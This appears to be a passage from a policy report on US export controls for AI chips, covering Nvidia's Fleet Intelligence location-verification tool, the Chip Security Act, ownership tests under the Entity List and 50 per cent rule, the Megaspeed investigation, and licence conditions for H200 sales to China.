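Nvidia built a version of this system before any law required one. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way for data centres to monitor their equipment. Customers could choose whether to install it, and Nvidia said it could read information about the chips but not change how they ran.

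The product is now called Fleet Intelligence and is on general sale. An operator installs a small program, called a host agent, on its servers to stream data to Nvidia's cloud service. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese account of reporting by The Register, lists power consumption, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay among the data. The hardware signs the data with its built-in certificate before they go to Nvidia. Nvidia and BIS can then compare the results with the data centre named on the export licence.

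On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the requirement applies to "neoclouds" (compute providers that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States, and the results will support BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is probably around one per cent of the AI chips in use, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

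Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on how the company's chips had reached China. He said Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia did not disclose any penalty for customers that fail to comply.

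The tool's strongest check, attestation, may also not cover most of the chips that smugglers handled in 2024 and 2025. *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*, a page by the software vendor Saturn Cloud, lists support for three generations of Nvidia chips but limits attestation to the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation. Without a signature, Nvidia cannot be sure which chip the data came from, and an operator might send figures from another machine. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on the H100, so its hardware is not the obstacle. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was looking into support for older models.

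The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds. A front company that plans to send its servers to China will not install the program, even if it promises to, and Nvidia will find out only if somebody asks why the chips have not appeared. Fleet Intelligence will probably be most useful against a provider that runs a real data centre and secretly sells some of its chips.

### The Chip Security Act

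As of 4 December 2026, no US law required exporters to verify where their chips were, but Congress was close to passing one. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House. The stated aims of the House bill, *Chip Security Act* (2025), were to help detect smuggling and to allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Later that year, Huizenga drafted a version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the amendment did not become law.

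The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga again proposed adding a chip security section to the defence bill, in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The House passed its defence bill 219–206 on 22 July, but the Senate's had stalled after a failed procedural vote, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

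The Act cleared its last big obstacle on 3 December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final defence package, as House and Senate leaders already had. Her unnamed sources expected the text within days, with minimal changes to the Act. Both houses still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, but the Act will probably become law, because Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

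The committee's version of the Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", but it lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and does not require delay-based verification. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) gave on-site audits, legal attestations (formal statements by people, not cryptographic signatures from chips) and location trackers as possible examples. Commerce could therefore satisfy the Act with audits and attestations alone, if it judged that these would reliably reveal diversion.

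The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill did, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). If the committee's deadlines survive and the Act takes effect in December 2026, the latest dates would be as follows.

| Step | Version of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
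| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The reporting rule may matter more than the choice of mechanism. Under the committee's text, BIS would have to be told whenever a mechanism failed, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. A smuggler could then no longer escape notice just by disconnecting the chip.

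Rehman, who claims no legal experience and had only read the bill, pointed out two other weaknesses. The bill mentions "periodic" audits, but an operator that knew the dates could prepare for them, so inspectors would need to arrive at short notice. It also allows but does not require Commerce to record each exported chip's location and user. Both criticisms seem right. Without that record, BIS would depend on exporters to notice that a chip had stopped responding.

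### The dispute over tracking chips

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors and argued against building them in. Supporters of the Act answer that timing a chip's reply requires neither a backdoor nor a "kill switch" to disable chips remotely. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, adds that the software could not detect which models a chip was training or what data it was processing, and that operators already collect more revealing information, such as power consumption.

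This answer is convincing for the bare method, in which a chip only signs a number, but less so for Fleet Intelligence, which streams operating data to Nvidia. Lava's research illustrates the risk. Lava found the B300s through publicly exposed copies of another Nvidia monitoring tool, which revealed chip models and unique identifiers. It also found a flaw that let an attacker crash the monitoring. Most operators could avoid such leaks by configuring their systems properly. Even so, a foreign government that wanted only to prove where its chips were would have good reason to ask for the simplest software that can do so.

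In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and others called the Act's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their feasibility, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Some critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while the bill then allowed 180 days. Supporters replied that Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary key and that the software could be ready in as little as six months.

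The estimated costs are low. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A wider network would cost more. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over a million exported chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip a year, and a chip can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. The demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google cloud servers, so a regulator might not need to buy its own.

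CBO estimated that the whole Act would cost the government about $12 million in its first years, and that the cost to companies would fall below the legal threshold for an expensive mandate. Neither estimate includes operators' costs of investigating false alarms, which could be considerable if there are few servers and networks are slow.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia required customers to adopt its own tracking tool, which made the industry's doubts about the feasibility of tracking much harder to defend. It is still unclear how well such tools work against someone determined to cheat, because a demonstration with a willing operator does not test that.

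After Lava's findings, an Nvidia spokesperson also called smuggling "a nonfactor" and said that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent". That figure covers only the schemes that investigators discovered and took to court. Epoch AI, which tried to account for undiscovered schemes, estimated that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

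The objection about foreign trust is harder to settle. If foreign governments see American chips as surveillance devices, they may buy from Huawei or another Chinese company instead, and the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to check where the chips are. Chinese chips were well behind American ones in quality and quantity when Transformer described this argument in September 2025, which limited the risk.

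Supporters reply that verification would help exports. They say BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which allow more chips to be diverted. The CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS could approve more sales if it could check where the chips went. CNAS made a related proposal in June 2025 for software that would let owners prove a chip was not in China.

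This reply holds only if BIS loosens its rules in return, which the Act does not require. The November 2026 rule instead added licence requirements for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. A Malaysian operator that installs tracking software and still has to wait for a licence gains very little. BIS could reward such buyers by offering faster approval to those whose chips respond reliably to location checks.

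Critics also doubt that knowing a chip's location is very useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before the November 2026 rule. By that estimate, rented chips gave China more compute than smuggled ones, although the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI figures may cover different totals or dates.

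Delay-based verification cannot detect rented compute, and its supporters mostly present it only as a tool against smuggling. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that closing some loopholes makes the others more important. If the new limits on renting work, Chinese companies that can no longer use chips in Johor will have more reason to buy smuggled chips in Shenzhen, and location checks will become more useful.

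## Establishing who owns and controls the compute

A chip's location does not show who owns it. Two H100s in the same Johor data centre will respond to a location server equally quickly, even if one belongs to a Malaysian telephone company and the other to a subsidiary of a Shenzhen firm. US law treats those owners differently, so BIS and the companies that sell the chips have to find out who owns or controls each buyer, and their conclusion can depend on which test they apply.

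### Five ways to classify a buyer

The easiest test is the country where a company is registered. A seller can look this up in minutes, but founders can register a company in a country where they do no business. A regulator can look instead at where the company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. It can also add up the shares that particular companies hold and compare the total with a threshold, usually 50 per cent. Or it can look at who has actual control over what happens to the chips, which may come from a contract, a loan or being the only customer.

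Apex Enterprise Solutions, a procurement company in Singapore, has a Chinese ultimate parent if a regulator goes by headquarters, but not if it goes by place of registration. According to company records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026), Apex's immediate holding company and its ultimate holding company, Alibaba Group Holding, are both Cayman Islands firms. But Alibaba runs its business from the Chinese city of Hangzhou.

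Checking who owns a data centre does little to establish who uses its chips. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of data centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global figure in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. A Malaysian-owned data centre passes any test that looks only at the owner's shares or headquarters, even if all its customers are Chinese.

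### A chain of two majorities

Suppose A is a compute provider registered and run in Singapore. B, a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, owns 60 per cent of A. C, a Shenzhen company on the Entity List (the US trade blacklist), owns 55 per cent of B. Unconnected investors own the rest of A and B.

C's financial stake in A is the product of the two shares:

0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33, or 33 per cent.

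If A and B pay out all their profits, C gets 33 cents of every dollar of A's profit. But C can still decide who rents A's chips. Its majority stake in B lets it choose B's directors, who vote B's 60 per cent of A's shares and so choose A's directors.

| Test | What the regulator finds | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Place of registration | Singapore | Singaporean |
| Headquarters | Singapore | Singaporean |
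| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Shenzhen, through two majority stakes | Chinese parent, so A needs a licence for advanced AI chips |
| Ownership, multiplying the stakes | 33 per cent | Below 50 per cent, so no restriction |
| Ownership, checking each link | 55 per cent, then 60 per cent | Restricted whenever BIS's 50 per cent rule is in force |
| Actual control | C can choose A's directors, unless other investors have a veto | C controls A |

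The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies its ownership rule separately at each link in a chain of owners. According to its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the rule restricts any company that is at least half owned by firms on the Entity List or by unlisted firms that are themselves restricted because of their owners. If a restricted firm C owns 55 per cent of B, and B owns 60 per cent of A, then B and A are both restricted, even though multiplying the two stakes would give C only 33 per cent of A.

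This prevents a blacklisted firm from escaping by adding another holding company, but it can produce strange results. If C owned exactly half of the first company in a chain of four, and each company owned exactly half of the next, C would have a financial stake of about 6 per cent in the last company, and the rule would still restrict that company. If C directly owned 49 per cent of A, the rule would not apply to A, even if the other shareholders were so scattered that C controlled A in practice.

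National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) confirms that the rule depends on ownership, not control, so board seats or management rights alone do not trigger it. However, exporters must add together the stakes of different listed firms, so two listed firms that own 30 and 20 per cent of a company reach the threshold together.

### Headquarters and the May 2026 guidance

The ultimate-parent test matters most for AI chips because it applies to ordinary Chinese companies as well as blacklisted ones. The licence requirement based on headquarters dates from November 2023, but for a year from May 2025 many sellers were unsure whether it still applied.

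The confusion came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It also moved the 2023 requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the new rule, some sellers asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the uncertainty on 12 May 2026. It found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect.

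BIS answered the sellers with guidance on 31 May 2026. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that the guidance confirmed the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covered only buyers with no headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates therefore needed a licence, just as its parent did.

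Until further notice, the guidance let "bona fide operators of data centers" keep using, storing and servicing the chips they had, if they otherwise complied with the regulations. BIS did not define "bona fide" or say how long this would last. It also reminded companies that they could report their own violations, which Mondaq (2026) describes as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. An operator that bought chips during the confusion could therefore keep using them, while its supplier might still face enforcement over the sale.

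In November 2026 the government formally withdrew and replaced the Diffusion Rule, Reuters reported. The new rule uses the same headquarters tests for data centres' customers. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can avoid the new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries if it reports to BIS, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

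A test based on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered can fail to identify who controls the company. If a Chinese businessman directly owns a Singaporean company, there may be no parent company for a regulator to locate, since an individual has no headquarters. A company can also sell a controlling stake to a friendly buyer in another country and keep the same managers and customers, which changes its ultimate parent but perhaps nothing else.

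### The Entity List and its 50 per cent rule

BIS began the Entity List in 1997 to identify companies that might help others build weapons of mass destruction, and has since added companies for many other national security reasons. Anyone who sends a listed company goods covered by US export controls needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. Historically, an entry restricted only the company it named, so a listed firm could buy through an unlisted subsidiary.

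BIS closed this gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, usually called the 50 per cent rule. It also applies to companies owned by firms on BIS's military end-user list and by some people and firms under US sanctions. If a company has several restricted owners, exporters must generally follow the strictest set of restrictions. The rule covers only foreign companies, so it does not apply to a US company with a blacklisted majority owner, although that company must still obey export law.

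The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own controls on rare earth minerals. It was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the day before, BIS published a rule extending the suspension through 10 January 2027, matching an extension of the truce.

Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out that BIS left the text of the 50 per cent rule unchanged and set aside the public's comments for later. The rule was not in effect in early December 2026, so an unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm was not automatically restricted. The rule will return in January unless BIS acts again.

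Lawyers disagree about what exporters must do while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. The rule added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for an exporter that knows a listed firm owns part of a customer but cannot tell whether the stake reaches half. The exporter must then find out, get a licence or confirm that an exception applies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that this duty continues during the suspension. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's 2025 notice, which suspended all the changes the rule had made to the regulations. Checking remains sensible, since a seller that ignores obvious warning signs can break the older rules.

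BIS estimated that the first suspension would save 245 licence applications in a year. That seems low for a rule covering the subsidiaries of every listed company, probably because most sellers would drop a restricted customer rather than apply for a licence they expected BIS to refuse. The estimate also leaves out the work sellers must do to research the owners of customers who turn out to be unrestricted.

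National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool in talks with China, which makes it less useful as a control. Sellers have little reason to pay for ownership research if officials may suspend the rule again, and Chinese companies have had more than a year to reduce their stakes to 49 per cent.

### Megaspeed

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-east Asia by 2025. Its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Whether Megaspeed needed licences for the hardware depended mainly on who its ultimate parent was.

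Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International, a name it shared with a Chinese gaming company. A New York Times investigation, cited in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, described its parent as backed by state investors. Singapore company records cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* show that in March 2023 the firm took its present name, passed to Huang Le Limited, and gained a new director, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. That November, Swiftdata, a newly formed Singaporean company, became its sole owner.

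Huang left the board that month, and Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, joined it the same day. Tan is the only director of both companies. But a director may own none of a company's shares, so his directorships do not establish who ultimately owned Megaspeed.

The register was also misleading about who ran Megaspeed. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described Alice Huang as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller of the company in 2025, more than a year after she had left the board. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025.

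Megaspeed's accounts suggest that who owned its shares mattered less than who supplied its money. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* reports that the company's assets rose from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion in 2024, while its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion. Shareholders' own money therefore paid for almost none of the growth.

Much of the rest seems to have come from Apex, Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* reports that Megaspeed's documents record a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a separate $1.52 billion order for 440 systems, both under an agreement with Apex to supply computing power. Each comes to about $3.45 million a system, so if the deposit and the order are comparable, the customer put down roughly the full price of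 the hardware in advance. The documents do not identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* adds that the available records do not give Alibaba's shareholding in Megaspeed, if it had one, or show whether Alibaba ran any part of the company.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. On 24 June, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the two departments' joint statement of 16 November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed.

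Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into whether companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. The ministry's account in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026) shows how hard this was to establish from one country. Police needed records from the server maker Super Micro, which gave "limited cooperation", and the ministry says repeated requests to US authorities brought little help.

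The case became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026, and the publicity has mixed findings with suspicions. Both are set out below as they stood at the start of December.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | US criminal investigation; press reports that some servers reached a Shanghai company | Unproven; Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls |
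| Megaspeed made false declarations in Singapore | Police investigation | Continuing, with six other people also under investigation |
| Alice Huang committed offences over those declarations | Same investigation | Police found insufficient evidence in February 2026 |
| She understated her role at Megaspeed | Police assessment | Stern warning and a ban on re-entering Singapore, with no trial |
| She worked for Chinese intelligence | Suspicions of US officials | Unproven; China calls the claim groundless |
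| Apex lent to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and took security over its assets | Company records and press reports | Documented, but the amount secured is undisclosed |
| Apex diverted chips | Its blacklisting over the risk of diversion | Alibaba denies it |

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will review licence applications for them with a presumption of denial. Listing a company is an administrative decision that does not require BIS to prove a crime. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and promised to challenge it.

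The five others are Swiftdata, three Malaysian subsidiaries and one in Thailand. Megaspeed also owns 99 per cent of an Indonesian cloud company, which is not among them. According to shipping data cited in The Business Times' *英伟达芯片审查风波中，阿里巴巴与Megaspeed的融资联系经由新马子公司被追踪* (2026), it is one of the two main recipients of Megaspeed's goods. Under the 50 per cent rule, the Entity List restrictions would have applied to it automatically. Since November 2026 it has needed a licence for advanced chips anyway, because it is in Indonesia, but it does not face the presumption of denial or the wider restrictions on other goods. Megaspeed's US subsidiary will not be covered even when the rule returns, because the rule applies only to foreign companies. The rule also extends restrictions only to companies that a listed company owns, not to its owners, so listing Apex does not restrict Alibaba.

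Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, also objected that BIS had not given Megaspeed's entry a Footnote 4 designation, which would have extended US controls to more goods made abroad with American technology. Because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, he argued, the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and the presumption of denial is a real addition, so the remaining gap concerns less powerful chips.

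### Leased and pledged chips, and insolvent providers

A finance company that leases a server to a compute provider can usually take it back if the provider stops paying, and will get it back anyway when the lease ends. A regulator therefore has to check both companies. If the finance company is Singaporean and the provider has a Chinese ultimate parent, checking only the server's owner would miss the company that has the chips.

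Under a pledge, also called a security interest, the borrower still owns and operates the chips, but the lender has a claim on them if the borrower defaults. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged assets to Apex on 18 June 2024, and Malaysian records showed the pledge as still active on 11 November 2026. The Straits Times lists the collateral as specified computer and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights, while *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that describes it as the entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, so the difference could matter a great deal to its other creditors.

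Apex could influence Speedmatrix without owning any of its shares, and no test based on shareholdings would detect that influence. Lenders commonly forbid borrowers to sell or move pledged equipment without permission. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba was also one of Megaspeed's main customers in the region, so the same group was both lending against the servers and renting computing power. If the group had stopped renting, Speedmatrix might have struggled to repay the loan, and Apex could then have claimed the servers.

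Now that both companies are on the Entity List, Apex would probably need a BIS licence to take delivery of Speedmatrix's servers, even within Malaysia, because US law covers transfers inside a foreign country. BIS would presumably refuse. A Malaysian court might still recognise Apex's claim, since it applies Malaysian law. Speedmatrix could then keep the servers for a long time because Apex, its lender, could not lawfully collect them, though Speedmatrix could not easily get spare parts.

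Control changes again if a provider becomes insolvent (unable to pay its debts). The details vary by country, but an administrator or liquidator usually takes over from the directors, and the parent company loses control even though it remains the registered shareholder. Leased servers generally go back to the lessor. Lenders with security are paid first from the sale of pledged servers, and other creditors share what is left. A customer that has prepaid for computing power is usually one of those other creditors, unless it holds a pledge of its own.

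When a data centre operator goes bankrupt, the liquidator tries to raise as much money as possible, and the highest bidder for its used AI servers may be an intermediary for a Chinese company. US export controls still apply to the sale, but a liquidator in Kuala Lumpur may never have dealt with them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reduce this risk by asking for the names of lenders and lessors when it licenses the original sale, so that it knows in advance who is likely to end up with the chips.

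### Following the chain

An investigator starts with the buyer's entry in its national company register, which typically names the directors and often the shareholders. If a shareholder is a company, the investigator looks that up too, and continues until the chain reaches people or a firm with widely traded shares. Company accounts can save time because they often name the ultimate holding company, as Apex's records did. Registers of pledges, such as the Malaysian one that revealed Apex's security, show who has lent against the equipment. Trade data show which subsidiaries received the equipment.

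Visiting a company's office often reveals more than reading its documents. When The Straits Times visited Megaspeed's office in October 2025, it found no activity, and a neighbouring tenant said the office had always been empty. In November 2026, the newspaper found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address. The design firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed. Swiftdata then changed its registered address to Megaspeed's office.

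A company with no staff can be legal, and many corporate groups use such firms to hold assets or separate risks. It becomes suspicious when it buys billions of dollars of hardware that somebody has to install and run. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia should have noticed, because its customers were "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has maintained that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China.

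Shell companies hide their owners best in places whose registers do not publish shareholders. An investigator there can find the shell company's name but not its owner's, which only a court or the local government can demand. Even a public register may name a nominee, a person who holds shares for somebody else under a private agreement. Ownership can also change the day after a seller checks it. Sellers can ask customers to declare their owners and report any change, and compute providers face similar duties in their know-your-customer (KYC) checks, but a dishonest customer can sign a false declaration.

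Red Flag 29 does not solve this problem, because it applies only when the exporter already knows that a listed firm has a stake, and a secret register can hide the stake completely. BIS could instead require buyers of large numbers of AI chips to prove who their owners are, and refuse those who cannot. Some honest companies with secretive investors would lose the sale or have to restructure, but the burden of opaque ownership would fall on the buyer that chose it.

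## Conditions on buying chips

BIS looks into who owns a buyer because ownership helps determine whether the seller needs a licence and how BIS will judge the application. A licence covers the buyer, site and use that the seller described, and US law treats a later change of user or use as a transfer that may need its own permission. BIS can also require the buyer to meet certain duties, such as screening its own customers, for as long as it has the chips.

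### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS carried this out with the January 2026 rule, which moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 TPP, and so does AMD's MI325X.

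The milder policy applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries, for transfers inside China and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Singapore, although US officials can visit a site in Singapore far more easily.

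TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China have to go first to the United States, where they undergo laboratory tests and would presumably incur a 25 per cent import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Press accounts of this payment differ. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that BIS's rule gives the government 25 per cent of revenue, while CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Jensen Huang had agreed to hand over 15 per cent. The rule contains neither payment. The 25 per cent is a separate tariff that took effect on the same day, and the 15 per cent probably comes from an earlier arrangement.

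A seller gets case-by-case review only if it certifies that it meets a list of conditions. Some conditions end when the chips leave the United States, and others continue for years.

| Condition | What the seller must show | How long it matters |
|---|---|---|
| US supply | Exports will not delay US customers' orders or take foundry capacity from them | Until export |
| Cap | Exports to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of US shipments of the same product | At application |
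| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the specifications of each shipment | Until export |
| KYC checks | The recipient has procedures to keep barred users out, including remote ones | As long as the recipient has the chips |
| Remote users | A list of intended remote users that are in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Macau or six other countries | As long as the recipient rents the chips out |
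| Trained models | A recipient that rents out compute will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | After training, even if the chips have gone |
| Site security | The recipient's physical security measures | As long as the recipient has the chips |

BIS calculates the cap in aggregate TPP, but because it compares shipments of the same product, and every chip has the same TPP, this amounts to counting chips. If Nvidia had shipped 2 million H200s to customers in the United States for use there, it could export up to 1 million to China and Macau. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so the limit never falls, but it will stop rising when American customers move on to newer chips.

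The cap also depends on the seller knowing where its American customers use their chips. CBS News reported that some of Nvidia's American customers had passed their chips on to firms in Southeast Asia. For every two such chips that a seller wrongly counts as used in the United States, the cap allows one more for China. BIS says it will routinely check the sellers' certifications, but it has no registry to check them against.

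The laboratory tests a sample from each batch, mainly to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. Testing can catch a mislabelled chip but does not show who will use it.

The conditions on users are much harder to enforce. The seller must confirm that no barred user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The seller has to rely on what the Chinese buyer says about its customers. To check those statements, BIS would need the buyer's records, which the Chinese government could withhold. Location checks would not help, because the chips are allowed to be in China. BIS can refuse the next licence if it learns of a breach, but this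 deters only buyers who still want American chips.

### The licences granted and the chips delivered

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's records of licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. Sellers had applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). The number approved is nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

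Four of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it links to the Chinese military.

| Buyer | Chips sought | Chips approved | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then again in June |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then again in June |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | Briefly in February 2026, then again in June |

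Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. Chris McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out any serious security review. Business Today points out that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the Pentagon's list when officials approved their licences. The January rule also bars companies on BIS's Entity List and "military end users", but does not mention the Pentagon's list. These facts explain how BIS could approve the sales, but they only partly answer McGuire's criticism, because Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list for about a year when the rule took effect, and the rule's ban on military use gave BIS a reason to look closely at it.

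The House Foreign Affairs Committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use intermediaries that the committee described as possible fronts for chip smuggling. If that is right, conditions on the final buyer would have given little protection, because the chips might never have reached that buyer.

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the published records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". Reuters reported in May that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

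Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation products, not only the H200. It also cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for China's permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

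The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with the number of chips reported in Hong Kong. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, it would pay for only 96,000. Nvidia may not have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the reported number may be too high. Chinese companies had probably received tens of thousands of licensed H200s on the mainland.

The chips in Hong Kong also show a gap in the conditions. US law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had reached the country named on their licences. But chips held up on the way are presumably in someone else's warehouse, whereas the sellers had described the security of the buyers' own sites.

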